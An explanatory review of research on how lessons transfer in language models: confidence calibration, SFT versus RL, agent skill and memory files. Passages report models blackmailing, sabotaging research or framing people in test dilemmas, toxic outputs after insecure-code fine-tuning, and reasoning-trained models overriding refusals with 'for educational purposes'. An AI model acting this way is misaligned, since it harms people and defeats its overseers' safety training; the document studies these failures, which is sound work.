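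| Source of the correction | Average overconfidence in the source | Reduction on SQuAD 2.0 | Reduction on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 18 points | 31% | 34% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 33 points | 59% | 50% |
| TruthfulQA | 33 points | 57% | 45% |

The models were equally overconfident on SQuAD 2.0 and TruthfulQA, and the two corrections were almost interchangeable. MMLU's correction was about half the size the other two sets needed, so it helped them less. SQuAD 2.0's correction was just under twice the size MMLU needed, but it still reduced the error there by 30%, compared with 50% for MMLU's own correction. The study reports a 62% reduction when TruthfulQA's correction was applied to MMLU, but that figure is doubtful because the corresponding drop of 0.21 is as large as the models' average error on MMLU before any correction.

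Yeh and colleagues likewise conclude that a correction transfers when the miscalibration is in the same direction in both domains, and that it works best when the miscalibration is similar in size. This can explain both their results and those of Ma and colleagues. Confidence was too high on average in every domain in both studies, but the required corrections differed by a factor of less than two in one study and more than three in the other.

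The rule does not explain every result. When Yeh and colleagues used the wording of the original answers as the confidence score, the models were overconfident by 29 points on SQuAD 2.0 and only 5 on MMLU. A correction fitted on SQuAD 2.0 was nearly six times too large for MMLU and should have increased the error there, but it cut it by 22%. The original error on MMLU was about 21 points, so most of it can't have come from a uniform 5-point excess. The wording was also barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Platt scaling can draw such scores closer together, which removes some of the error even if the average score is still wrong.

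### Reading confidence from inside the model

The corrections so far use a single number, the model's raw confidence. When Llama's raw confidence is near 1 on both easy and hard problems, a formula based only on that number can't distinguish them. A language model's hidden states, the internal values it computes as it processes text, contain much more information.

In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) describe a method called CoCal. While the language model Qwen3-8B was learning to solve about 40,000 mathematics problems, they recorded its hidden states and whether each answer was right. They then trained a small separate network to predict correctness from the hidden states of the finished answer.

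One version of this network had an ECE of 0.10 on both new mathematics problems and factual questions, although Qwen's accuracy fell from 64% to 31%. The network's confidence fell too. On one factual set, its confidence averaged 35%, and 32% of the answers were right. On an easier set, its confidence was too low, averaging 44% when 57% of the answers were right.

The network's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones transferred less well. In another version of the network, the AUROC fell from 0.90 in mathematics to 0.73 on factual questions. Asking Qwen each factual question ten times and measuring agreement among its answers gave a slightly better AUROC of 0.74, but the ECE was 0.32.

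CoCal's varied training data may have helped. It included answers from the finished Qwen model and from earlier stages of Qwen's training, when Qwen made more mistakes. When Ni and colleagues trained the same kind of network only on the finished model's answers, its ECE was 0.12 in mathematics and 0.18 on factual questions.

Kale also used hidden states but found no reliable transfer between subjects. To estimate confidence before the model had written an answer, which takes less computation, Kale trained one predictor on hidden states recorded after the answer, then trained a second to reproduce the first one's estimates from hidden states recorded beforehand. With 500 training examples, the second predictor's ECE averaged 0.19 across five open-weight models. On a new set of questions from the same subject, it rose to 0.27, still better than the 0.31 of a predictor trained directly on right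 and wrong answers. When the predictors were transferred between factual recall, logic and mathematics, this advantage was inconsistent, and performance was substantially worse than within a subject.

Several differences could explain why CoCal transferred and Kale's predictor did not. CoCal uses the hidden states of a complete answer, which may contain signs of error that aren't there before the model starts writing. In Kale's tests within a single subject, predictors were better calibrated when they used hidden states from after the answer. CoCal was also trained on far more data.

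The studies also used different standards of success. Yeh and colleagues compared corrected confidence with uncorrected confidence that was much too high, so almost any moderate reduction would have counted as transfer. Kale set a harder standard by testing whether one trained predictor could beat another on a subject new to both. Kale's balanced samples also made accuracy more similar across subjects, so a general reduction in confidence could help less. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each matters.

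Fitting the correction on the target domain avoids most of this uncertainty, and it may not take many marked answers. Ma and colleagues found that 50 were often enough for a substantial improvement. The hard problems needed fewer than the easy ones, because a small random sample of easy problems may contain hardly any confident mistakes to learn from.

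## What carries over when a language model is trained on a narrow task?

Correcting a model's stated confidence leaves the model itself unchanged. Fine-tuning changes its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its output, and the model uses the same weights for every subject. Training on mathematics can therefore alter how it writes code, or how it responds to someone who asks for help with a crime. (AI agents can also store lessons as text and leave the weights alone, which the next section covers.)

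### Copying examples and earning rewards

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers. For a question *x* and an example answer made of the tokens y₁ to y_T, training minimises

L = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y₁ … y_{t−1})

averaged over the examples. A token to which the model gives a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the sum, and one at 90% adds only 0.11. Every token counts, so the model learns an example's wording and layout along with its reasoning.

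In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers and a program scores them. Training maximises

J = E[r(x, y)] − β · E[log(p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x))]

where *r* is the score, for instance 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The part weighted by β penalises the model for moving far from p_ref, usually the model as it was before this training. In a popular version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model answers each question several times, and answer *i* gets the weight

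A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

If two of eight answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets a score of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes answers like the right ones more likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from them. Any solution that ends in the right answer gets the same score, so the model isn't trained to copy one author's wording.

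### The case for reinforcement learning

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained Meta's open-weight model Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks, then tested it with one rule changed in each. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a street-navigation task, the model gave compass directions in training and directions such as "left" or "slightly right" in the test. The table shows the share of games solved, or of navigation steps taken correctly, under the changed rule.

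| Task | Starting model | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, shown as an image | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, with street images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The instructions stated which rule applied, yet the model's score still fell from 81% to 1%, so declaring a limit does not guarantee that a model will respect it. A model that keeps answering "north" when the instructions call for "left" would score about that badly. RL did better in all four tests, but in the card game it added only about three points, and the model still failed about 85% of the time. RL also needed some SFT first to teach the model to give its answers in a stable format.

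Later work found the same advantage in other settings. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) reports that RL consistently beat SFT in legal translation, and cites a medical study in which RL was 8 percentage points more accurate on out-of-distribution questions. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts the advantage for models that process images and text, and proposes narrowing it by filtering the SFT examples.

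### Was the comparison fair?

Two groups then asked whether earlier experiments had tested SFT fairly. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, first reproduced the usual result. After one pass through 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked solutions, Qwen3-14B was much better at mathematics, little better at some other subjects and worse at following instructions. When training continued for eight passes, scores outside mathematics typically dipped, recovered and ended above where they had started.

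Repetition accounted for much of the gain. The model started at 44% on graduate-level science questions. With the same number of training updates, eight passes through 2,500 problems raised its score to 60%, while one pass through 20,000 raised it to 47%.

The content of the examples mattered as well. The next table shows Qwen3-14B's scores after eight passes through about 20,000 examples of each kind.

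| Training examples | Competition mathematics | Coding | Graduate science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 38% | 44% | 64% |
| Mathematics with full working | 66% | 55% | 63% | 69% |
| The same, final solutions only | 17% | 40% | 48% | 72% |
| Mathematics, short human solutions | 14% | 20% | 38% | 53% |
| Arithmetic game with full working | 42% | 44% | 53% | 61% |

In the arithmetic game, as in Chu and colleagues' card game, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. But here SFT on the game improved performance in coding and science. The training examples included the search for a solution, with its failed attempts and checks, and Ren and colleagues think this procedure carried over. Chu and colleagues trained without such long reasoning, but they also used another model and a different kind of test, so the two results don't isolate the cause. The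 model also has to be capable enough. A 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 gained little or got worse on every benchmark after training on the same mathematics, and it kept writing very long answers.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, found that RL had more data to learn from than SFT typically does. In their RL run, the model made eight attempts at each question, while a typical SFT set has one correct solution per question. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on 12 tasks in other areas. RL raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on about 15,000 solutions did worse than RL, but SFT on 39,000 correct solutions, the number produced during RL, came close. With 98,000 incorrect solutions added, SFT matched RL, perhaps because failed solutions still contain sound steps.

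A mixture of data did even better and beat RL, but 90% of its examples came from the model already trained with RL, so the result doesn't show that a developer could have skipped RL.

Some of the measured gap may reflect answer format rather than reasoning. In the smaller runs, the model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, after SFT on answers from the larger Qwen3-14B, compared with 45.7% after RL. Random guessing would score much higher, so the model was probably giving answers in a form that the grading program could not read. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also describes work in which ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved reasoning scores, which suggests that models sometimes learn mainly a format.

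Ren and colleagues also compared SFT and RL on the same questions, with equal numbers of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning benchmarks, although they did not equalise the total computation. The 2025 result therefore holds for the kind of SFT that was common then, which made few passes through one short solution per question. RL's practical advantage is that it produces many varied solutions in the model's own style, so nobody has to collect them.

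### From office work to software

In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026), Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI, which sells training data, report transfer between less similar domains. They trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model, on 363 tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars, web research and similar office work, but no software engineering. A successful attempt typically took 30 to 40 rounds of tool use.

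The model first learned by supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 high-scoring attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6, because it rarely finished enough of a task to earn a reward. It then trained with reinforcement learning, making eight attempts per task and receiving a reward for each equal to the share of the task's criteria that attempt met.

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 40 office tasks held back from training | 10.0% | 27.5% |
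| Toolathlon (long tasks with many tools) | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| BFCL-V4 (calling software functions) | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (fixing real software projects) | 20.5% | 26.3% |

To explain the software result, Ritchie and colleagues examined the 103 tasks across three of these benchmarks that the original model had failed and the trained one passed, 77 of them from SWE-Bench Pro. Claude Opus 4.8 looked for the point where each failed attempt went wrong. The researchers checked its reports against the records and sorted the differences into four abilities.

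| Ability | A failure by the original model that the trained one avoided |
|---|---|
| Goal formation: choosing the right next target | Asked how often clicks led to store views, it divided clicks by views, got rates above 100% and carried on |
| State construction: gathering and keeping the facts the task needs | It discarded spreadsheet cells that held formulas, though the report needed their values |
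| Goal stability: keeping to the main requirements during detailed work | It ruled out a course for being at the wrong level, then chose it while repairing an overloaded semester |
| Verification: checking that the work is really done | It confirmed that new functions existed, but not whether other files still called the old ones |

These pairs do not establish the mechanism. Each pair compares a failed attempt with a successful one, and a successful attempt will nearly always show better aims or more thorough checks. The same differences would probably appear between a lucky and an unlucky attempt by one unchanged model.

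A better test was available. A rise of 5.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks is a net gain of 42, so if the trained model solved 77 new ones, it must have failed about 35 that the original had solved. If the original model shows the same four strengths in those 35 pairs, the abilities merely describe what success looks like. Ritchie and colleagues did not analyse them. (Their counts also don't quite agree: they list 12 newly solved tasks among the 40 held-out office tasks, but 27.5% of 40 is 11.)

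Statistics from all 731 tasks avoid this selection problem. The share of attempts in which the model ran a formal test rose from 38% to 73%, the average number of added lines fell from 416 to 112, and the model reread less of what it had already seen. So its working habits changed, most clearly in verification, but it is unclear whether the new habits caused the gain. The habits could have come from the office tasks, as Ritchie and colleagues propose, or from imitating Kimi. The study includes no results for a version with only the SFT stage or one trained on short tasks, and Ritchie and colleagues call the causal link a hypothesis. The gain is probably real for this model, since a split of 77 to 35 is too lopsided to be chance, but it comes from a single training run.

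### Insecure code and unrelated questions

The effects of training can also spread much further than a developer wants. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on conversations in which the assistant supplies code with security holes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the models then behaved in toxic ways on general prompts as well, an effect Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment. It was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. On open-ended questions that the researchers had selected, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and the original gave none.

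Narrow fine-tuning may erode the model's earlier safety training, which is the explanation *Re-Emergent Misalignment* favours. Alternatively, the model may learn what sort of character would write insecure code. The training examples fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "act against the user's interests". Pretraining has already exposed the model to many malicious characters, so the broad rule may be easier to learn.

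Betley and colleagues' control experiments favour the explanation based on character. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational. If bad code simply wore away safety training, the educational version should have done so too. But code written for a lesson on security doesn't suggest a malicious author. (Inoculation prompting, a training method discussed in a later section, relies on the same idea.)

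### Does competence carry over more readily than good conduct?

Some AI safety researchers expect a model's competence to survive a change of domain better than its good conduct. They argue that almost any task rewards competence, and even a badly designed coding exercise teaches something about coding. Good conduct depends on getting the training signal right, because if raters prefer flattery, the model learns to flatter. Competent systems can also discover their own mistakes. A model that has learned a wrong accounting rule may detect the error when the books don't balance, but a model that has learned to flatter gets no similar sign of error because its flattery wins approval.

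The point about mistakes holds only where there is feedback. Epic's sepsis score received no feedback at the hospitals that used it, and its errors of competence went unnoticed for years.

Ren and colleagues found the predicted pattern within a single training run. The long mathematics solutions that improved coding and science also made three models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Solutions to the same problems without the working did much less damage. Phrases used to justify helping, such as "for educational purposes", appeared in 67% of responses after training on full working, 31% after training on final solutions and 6% before training. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to persist through obstacles, including its own refusals. They started from models that had not yet been trained as assistants, so a finished product with stronger safety training might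 be less affected.

Emergent misalignment complicates the argument because bad conduct carried over very readily. Good conduct can carry over too. In *Beneficial Trait RL* (2026), Samyani and Jozdien describe an OpenAI study in which RL on realistic scenarios that reward traits such as truthfulness improved several measures of alignment. They reproduced the main results on the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B but found much weaker effects on other models, perhaps because newer models had less room to improve.

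The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which develops Claude. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples. They measured how often it took the unethical option in fictional dilemmas where an AI agent can reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

| Training examples | Amount of text (tokens) | Misaligned actions |
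|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI behaves well and reasons about ethics | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same kind, more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training a model on thousands of demonstrations of the right action barely carried over to dilemmas of nearly the same kind. Adding reasons to the demonstrations made them far more effective. A set of advice examples worked as well as the largest set of similar dilemmas and used a small fraction of the text, even though the user faces the choice in these examples and the AI only gives advice.

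Anthropic also runs automated audits that cover a wider range of misbehaviour than the test dilemmas. In these audits, training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misalignment, and the advice-trained model did best. The test dilemmas alone would not have revealed this difference. Similarly, Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such dilemmas, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Once developers train on cases like those in a test, they can no longer use a good score to predict how the model will behave elsewhere.

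It is unclear how much of this is due to the reasons. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrites each piece of advice to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of the values Claude should have), the misalignment rate was 19% instead of about 1%. So advice about dilemmas is not enough, and the quality of the answers matters a great deal. But rewriting may improve more than the reasons. The advice set also differs from the similar dilemmas in subject matter, so its advantage in the audits could come from either difference.

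Kutasov and colleagues think Claude falls back on what it learned in pretraining when safety training doesn't cover a situation. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which fits the character-based explanation of emergent misalignment. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit of the constitution documents also persisted through later RL, though the RL tasks were also about avoiding harm.

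These results count against a strong version of the argument, that good conduct hardly carries over at all. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) adds to that evidence. In the study, AI agents devised training methods to address, one at a time, ten failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on a benchmark held back from development, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Anthropic cautions that nobody tested whether the gains last through extensive RL on other tasks, where the argument predicts problems.

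In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on behalf of another Anthropic team that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be right, because Kutasov and colleagues searched through many sets of examples and highlighted the ones that carried over best, while their plain demonstrations failed in the way Lindsey describes. Lindsey's post sets out research priorities, so it is better evidence that the team has seen such failures than of how often they happen.

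Skills can also transfer poorly. Chu and colleagues' model lost nearly all its skill at navigation when the directions changed from words like "north" to words like "left". To show that skills transfer better than standards of conduct, an experiment would have to train one of each on equally narrow examples and test both equally far from the training data. None of these studies does that.

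## When do the lessons that AI agents write for themselves mislead them?

An AI agent is a language model plus the software that lets it open files, query databases and run commands. It can learn from its work without any change to its weights by writing notes and reading them later. The notes may be short entries in a large pool, usually called memories, or a longer file of instructions, called a skill and often named SKILL.md. Learning from notes has four steps.

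1. The agent attempts some tasks, and the software records its actions and their results.
2. A model reads the record, along with any feedback, and writes down what seems worth reusing.
3. When a new task arrives, the software loads the skill file, or searches the pool for notes whose wording resembles the task.
4. The agent works on the new task with those notes in front of it.

Anyone can read or correct a rule in such a file, unlike a rule stored in a network's weights. But the record in step 1 shows only what worked in particular cases, and the model in step 2 has to decide how generally to state the rule.

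### Rules that no model could know in advance

In *GDPevo*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much skill files help with office work. Their benchmark has 240 tasks in 24 groups, ranging from customer records and purchasing to health care and law. Each group simulates one business, with five training tasks and five test tasks. The tasks depend on the business's own rules, such as which sponsors get priority or when an invoice expires, and a model can't know these rules from pretraining. Each training task involves only some of the rules, and the test tasks combine them in new ways. For example, a test task might require a priority rule and a blacklist rule that never appeared together in training.

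When writing their skills, some agents saw the correct answers to the training tasks, some saw only scores for their own attempts over three rounds, and some saw neither. A program then graded the test answers against a list of weighted checks.

| | No skill | Skill from correct answers | Skill from scores | Skill from tasks alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.6% | 67.1% | 59.3% | 55.1% |
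| GPT-5.5 | 49.4% | 64.5% | 57.8% | 55.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 46.1% | 60.1% | 55.5% | 51.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (preview) | 43.6% | 48.8% | 47.2% | 46.2% |

The largest gain was 16.44 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 reached 91.6% when it worked with a person and had all the training material, including the grading notes. Even the best skills closed only about 40% of the gap to that score.

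The size of the gains partly reflects how Zhou and colleagues built the benchmark. They kept a group of tasks only if learning from the correct answers raised the test score by roughly 10 to 30 points in a trial run. GPT-5.5 ran those trials, so its average gain of 15 points is about what this selection would produce. The benchmark is therefore better evidence about which lessons work than about how often lessons help in ordinary offices.

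Zhou and colleagues also tested skills outside the business where the agents had learned them. They picked one group each from customer records, purchasing and investment, and tried each group's skill on the other two. Skills written from correct answers lowered the score in five of the six transfers, by as much as 5.0 points when an investment skill was used for purchasing. Skills written from scores helped in three of the six, by up to 6.5 points, and the worst loss was 1.0 point. Zhou and colleagues compare this to the broader transfer often reported for reinforcement learning. Each result rests on only five test tasks with three runs each, so the smaller differences may be chance.

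### A court clerk's rules without their conditions

Skills can also fail within the business they came from. One group of tasks simulates a court clerk's work after a hearing. The agent compares the case system with hearing notes, memos and financial records, then decides whether each matter is closed, dismissed, continued or pending. It uses those decisions to work out charges, payment schedules, docket entries and forms. The right answers depend on the jurisdiction, the processing date, the type of petition and the status of the case.

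DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 48.36% on the test cases without a skill. With a skill written from the correct answers, it scored 73.88% when it repeated the training cases but only 39.83% on the test cases. It also did worse on the test cases with a skill written from scores (45.71%) or from the tasks alone (41.34%) than with no skill.

The skill written from correct answers turned facts about the training cases into general policies. One source of records was authoritative for people's identities, but the skill made it authoritative for everything. Several training answers left out certain fees, so the skill listed those fees as ones never to charge. Some dates were about 30 days apart, so the skill set 30 days as the default deadline. It also described reporting more conflicts between records as the safer choice.

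In one test task, a case had been continued and had no final order, so the clerk could not yet close it or charge for it. Treating it as final would make the disposition, financial entry, docket action and document all wrong. The correct answer also listed seven conflicts between the records, while the skill led the agent towards nine. The agent scored 17.78% with the skill and 40.00% without it.

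A developer who checked the skill only on the training cases, where the missing conditions held, would probably have kept it.

GLM-5.2 had similar trouble with a clinical task. In training, a patient with a potassium level of 3.2 and no symptoms of an irregular heartbeat needed routine treatment and a follow-up at 08:00. A test patient had a level of 2.8 and did have such symptoms, which called for urgent escalation and a follow-up at 18:00. Reusing 08:00 was wrong because that time had been right for a routine case. The agent could already read the clinical protocol during the task, so a skill had little to add, and all three kinds of skill lowered the average score.

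Some skills in the same benchmark worked well. In a group about insurance claims, GLM-5.2 learned to take the amount currently allowed for each item and subtract what the insurer had already paid. That rule uses the current figures, so it still works when the patient, the drug and the price change. GLM-5.2's score rose from 51% to between 68% and 71%, depending on the feedback.

From these cases, Zhou and colleagues derive an audit with three parts. Each rule in a skill should identify the evidence that triggers it, the outputs it changes, and the conditions under which it stops applying. For a court rule about closing cases, the entry might look like this:

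| Part of the audit | "Close the case and enter the charges" |
|---|---|
| Triggering evidence | A final order in the case record |
| Outputs it changes | Disposition, financial entries, docket action, form |
| When it stops applying | The case is continued or pending. The charges themselves hold only for the jurisdiction and date of the fee schedule |

Zhou and colleagues devised the audit after seeing which skills had failed, by comparing four groups of tasks run with three models. They did not test whether skills that pass it perform better. An agent may also be unable to fill in the last row. If every training case comes from one county, the record can't show whether the county matters. The agent can still note that it has only seen that county, to warn the next user.

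### Lessons from corrected mistakes

*After the Fix* (Zhang and Lin, 2026) tested whether a lesson is safer once somebody has corrected and approved the work behind it. The test used pairs of related tasks. An agent first failed one task, then repaired its work with feedback from a simulated user until the result was accepted. Other runs attempted the second task with notes from before the repair, notes from after it, or no notes. The test used 100 pairs from ThinkingBox, a benchmark of insurance and consulting workflows, and 100 from APEX, which covers banking, law and consulting. In one version of the APEX test, the run on the second task also inherited the files changed during the first.

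| Share of second tasks accepted | ThinkingBox | APEX, with files | APEX, text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh start | 42% | 44% | 47% |
| Full history, before correction | 23% | 42% | 45% |
| Full history, after correction | 67% | 41% | 45% |
| Skill, before correction | 35% | 39% | 44% |
| Skill, after correction | 64% | 42% | 45% |

On ThinkingBox, agents succeeded 67% of the time with corrected experience, compared with 42% from a fresh start. Comparing corrected experience only with uncorrected experience would exaggerate the benefit. Correcting the full history turned 46 failures into successes, but in 22 of those cases an agent with no notes had also succeeded, so the correction only undid the harm from the bad notes.

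On APEX, correction brought no comparable gain. The averages stayed flat, but many individual outcomes changed. In the text-only version, correcting the full history turned ten failures into successes and ten successes into failures.

Zhang and Lin traced some of the difference to what the agents had learned. In ThinkingBox, an agent must open a ticket, do the work and then close the ticket. This rule applies whether the customer's request is approved or refused, so it carries over even when the second task has a different answer. Violations fell from 55 to two when the agents had the corrected history.

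One APEX task asked for a valuation with mid-year discounting, which assumes that money arrives halfway through each year. At a discount rate of 10%, a sum discounted over 5.5 years is worth about 5% more than the same sum discounted over six. The corrected skill described full-year discounting as approved by the user, which had been true of the earlier task. The agent calculated both versions and chose the full-year one, reporting 40.45 and 44.83 instead of the correct 41.62 and 46.22. Agents with no notes or uncorrected notes got the task right, but agents given any form of corrected notes failed.

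So the agent had both the right instruction and the right number, but an approval from another task outweighed them. Zhang and Lin caution that they selected such cases by hand and that these don't show how common the problem is or whether the word "approved" caused it.

The paired tasks were also more closely related in ThinkingBox, where both tasks in each pair came from the same family of workflows, than in APEX, where this was true of only 42 of the 100 pairs. Zhang and Lin ran each condition once per pair, and the ThinkingBox result is statistically weaker when whole families are the unit of analysis. The simulated user could draw on the grader's findings when giving feedback, so agents might learn less from ordinary users' corrections.

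### When lessons from elsewhere help

Some lessons remain useful across much larger changes of task. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents notes drawn only from other benchmarks, so an agent fixing a large software project might receive advice from programming competitions. For each task, the software retrieved the three notes that best matched it. The researchers compared four kinds of note, from a raw log of commands to a general insight without file names or other details.

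| Notes given to GPT-5 mini | Tasks solved within three attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 52.3% |
| Log of commands and results | 53.4% |
| Reusable sequence of commands | 53.8% |
| Summary of what happened and why | 54.6% |
| General insight | 56.0% |

The gain of 3.7 points from insights amounts to about 18 more tasks out of 491. Two other models gained 2.6 and 1.8 points. These gains are modest, but all three models improved using notes from different benchmarks. When GPT-5 sorted the newly solved tasks by how the notes had helped, only 5.5% of the benefit came from algorithms, and most came from working habits such as inspecting the code first, making small edits and writing a quick test.

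Those habits probably transfer because all the tasks use similar tools. Kim and colleagues also examined tasks that an agent solved without notes but failed with them. Some notes looked relevant but came from problems with a different structure, as when an agent applied a way of writing files in the language R to a C++ program. Others recommended checks that gave the agent false confidence, so it missed requirements the checks didn't cover. In a third group, the agent followed a good general practice even though the task required something else.

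Having a model screen the notes did not solve this. On three of the benchmarks, agents solved 58.4% of tasks without notes and 63.0% with notes chosen by similarity of wording. They solved 59.8% when a model picked the most helpful notes from a longer list, and 60.8% when it rewrote them to suit the task.

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, likewise found that skills mostly help agents act more reliably. They compared 528 sets of runs on command-line and similar tasks. Agents succeeded 61.9% of the time with skills, 59.1% with no notes and 55.9% with cleaned-up logs of the same past work. A language model judged that skills worked by giving the agent a procedure to follow in 65.7% of cases and by supplying missing facts in only 4.5%. But agents misapplied or ignored the guidance in 10.0% of the runs with skills. Often the advice was sound, but the agent had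 missed a condition or kept an assumption that no longer held.

Whether a note helps also depends on how much past work it covers. *Break It Down, Pass It On* (Feng, Bijoy and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on office work, data science and tasks involving several apps. Skills written from whole tasks lowered average success by 1.2 points when stored as text and by 4.1 when stored as code. When agents instead wrote one skill for each part of a task, text skills raised average success by 1.9 points and code skills by 0.5. A part such as looking up a contact recurs in many tasks, but the whole sequence rarely does.

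To estimate which skills will be useful, Feng and colleagues multiply two numbers:

utility = specificity × abstractness

Specificity is the chance that a skill resembles its closest task more than two random tasks resemble each other. Abstractness measures how evenly the skill's relevance is spread over all *N* tasks, and equals e^H / N, where *H* is the entropy of that spread. With four tasks, a skill that is equally relevant to all of them has an abstractness of 1. If 70% of its relevance falls on one task and 10% on each of the others, its abstractness is 0.64. Agents succeeded more often on tasks for which they retrieved higher-scoring skills, and agents given only the better half of a skill library did better than agents given the worse half.

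The score can be computed without test runs, but it measures how closely a note resembles a task, not whether the note is correct for that task. A note on full-year discounting would resemble many valuation tasks, including the one that required mid-year discounting.

Experience from several sources can help a skill generalise, though not reliably. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues, 2026) compared five systems that revise skills for handling documents. On new tasks, one system gained 18.0 points from varied experience but lost 1.4 from narrow experience. Another gained 8.3 points from varied experience and 0.4 from narrow. The other three changed little or got worse. With narrow experience, EvoSkill gained 14.9 points on its training tasks but lost 2.7 on new ones, much like the court skill.

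Belikova and colleagues also made two revised versions of a skill for PDF files, one for project managers, who summarise documents for executives, and one for data scientists, who extract data from documents. The revisions raised scores by 11.7 points for project managers and 6.2 points for data scientists. Swapping the two versions lowered scores by 4.8 to 7.5 points. Both roles used the same file type for different purposes, which the name "PDF skill" doesn't indicate.

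### What the notes leave out about their source

The studies above mostly favour general advice over detailed records, but research on automated heuristic design complicates this. In *Back to the Beginning of Heuristic Design*, Nguyen, Bui and colleagues (2026) used language models to invent scoring rules for route-planning software. They then offered what the model had learned on one problem as inspiration for another, either as finished code or as a design principle in words. The source was usually the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. One target was open vehicle routing, in which several vehicles with limited capacity serve customers and don't have to return to the depot.

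Across two search methods, four target problems and three sizes, transferred principles beat a fresh start in only nine of 24 comparisons, and transferred code did so in ten. Principles did less damage on average, widening the gap to the best known result in the study by 0.3 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for code. The results on open routing with 500 customers favour principles more strongly than the full set does. With one search method, transferred code widened the gap from 12.11% to 25.45%. With the other, a transferred principle narrowed it from 6.92% to 3.57%.

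Nguyen and colleagues warn that a principle can misdirect the search if the task description it was written from is misleading, or if the model's own assumptions about the task are wrong. The danger would be greater after a transfer, because the person using the principle may never see the original description.

Jiang and colleagues tested what happens when a model writes skills without knowing which past attempts failed. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro write skills for command-line tasks from three successful attempts and two failed ones. When the model knew which attempts had failed, its skills raised the success rate from 50.0% with no skill to 74.6%. When it saw the same attempts without those labels, its skills lowered the rate to 40.0%.

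Records of past successes can also omit which command format they use. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which agents doing household tasks in a text simulation received records that used an older format. Qwen2.5-14B completed 72.4% of the tasks without these records and 20.1% with them. Shortening the records to about an eighth of their length raised the completion rate only to 23.1%, so length was not the main problem. Updating the commands in 19 of 877 lines raised the rate to 82.1%.

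The old records were accurate and their methods still worked, but they lacked a note that their commands were for an earlier version of the simulation. Software could check the version automatically, but a condition such as the purpose of a PDF summary is harder to check that way.

### What separates the helpful lessons from the harmful ones

How much the tasks differ does not explain the results well. The court skill failed in the same simulated court where the agent learned it, while advice from programming competitions helped with large software projects. A lesson's generality doesn't explain them either. "Never charge this fee" is more general than "charge no fee in this jurisdiction before this date", but it is wrong more often.

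A better explanation is that a lesson misleads an agent when the facts that made it right no longer hold. Testing code before submitting it makes sense in almost any programming task, and the ticket rule holds for every request in the same system. The rule for insurance payments directs the agent to the current figures, so it still works when they change. The harmful lessons depended on a case's status, a client's preferred method or a format for commands, and the notes either omitted that fact or did not present it as a condition. In each of these cases, however, researchers identified the crucial fact after seeing the failure, and they have not shown that an agent could have identified it beforehand.

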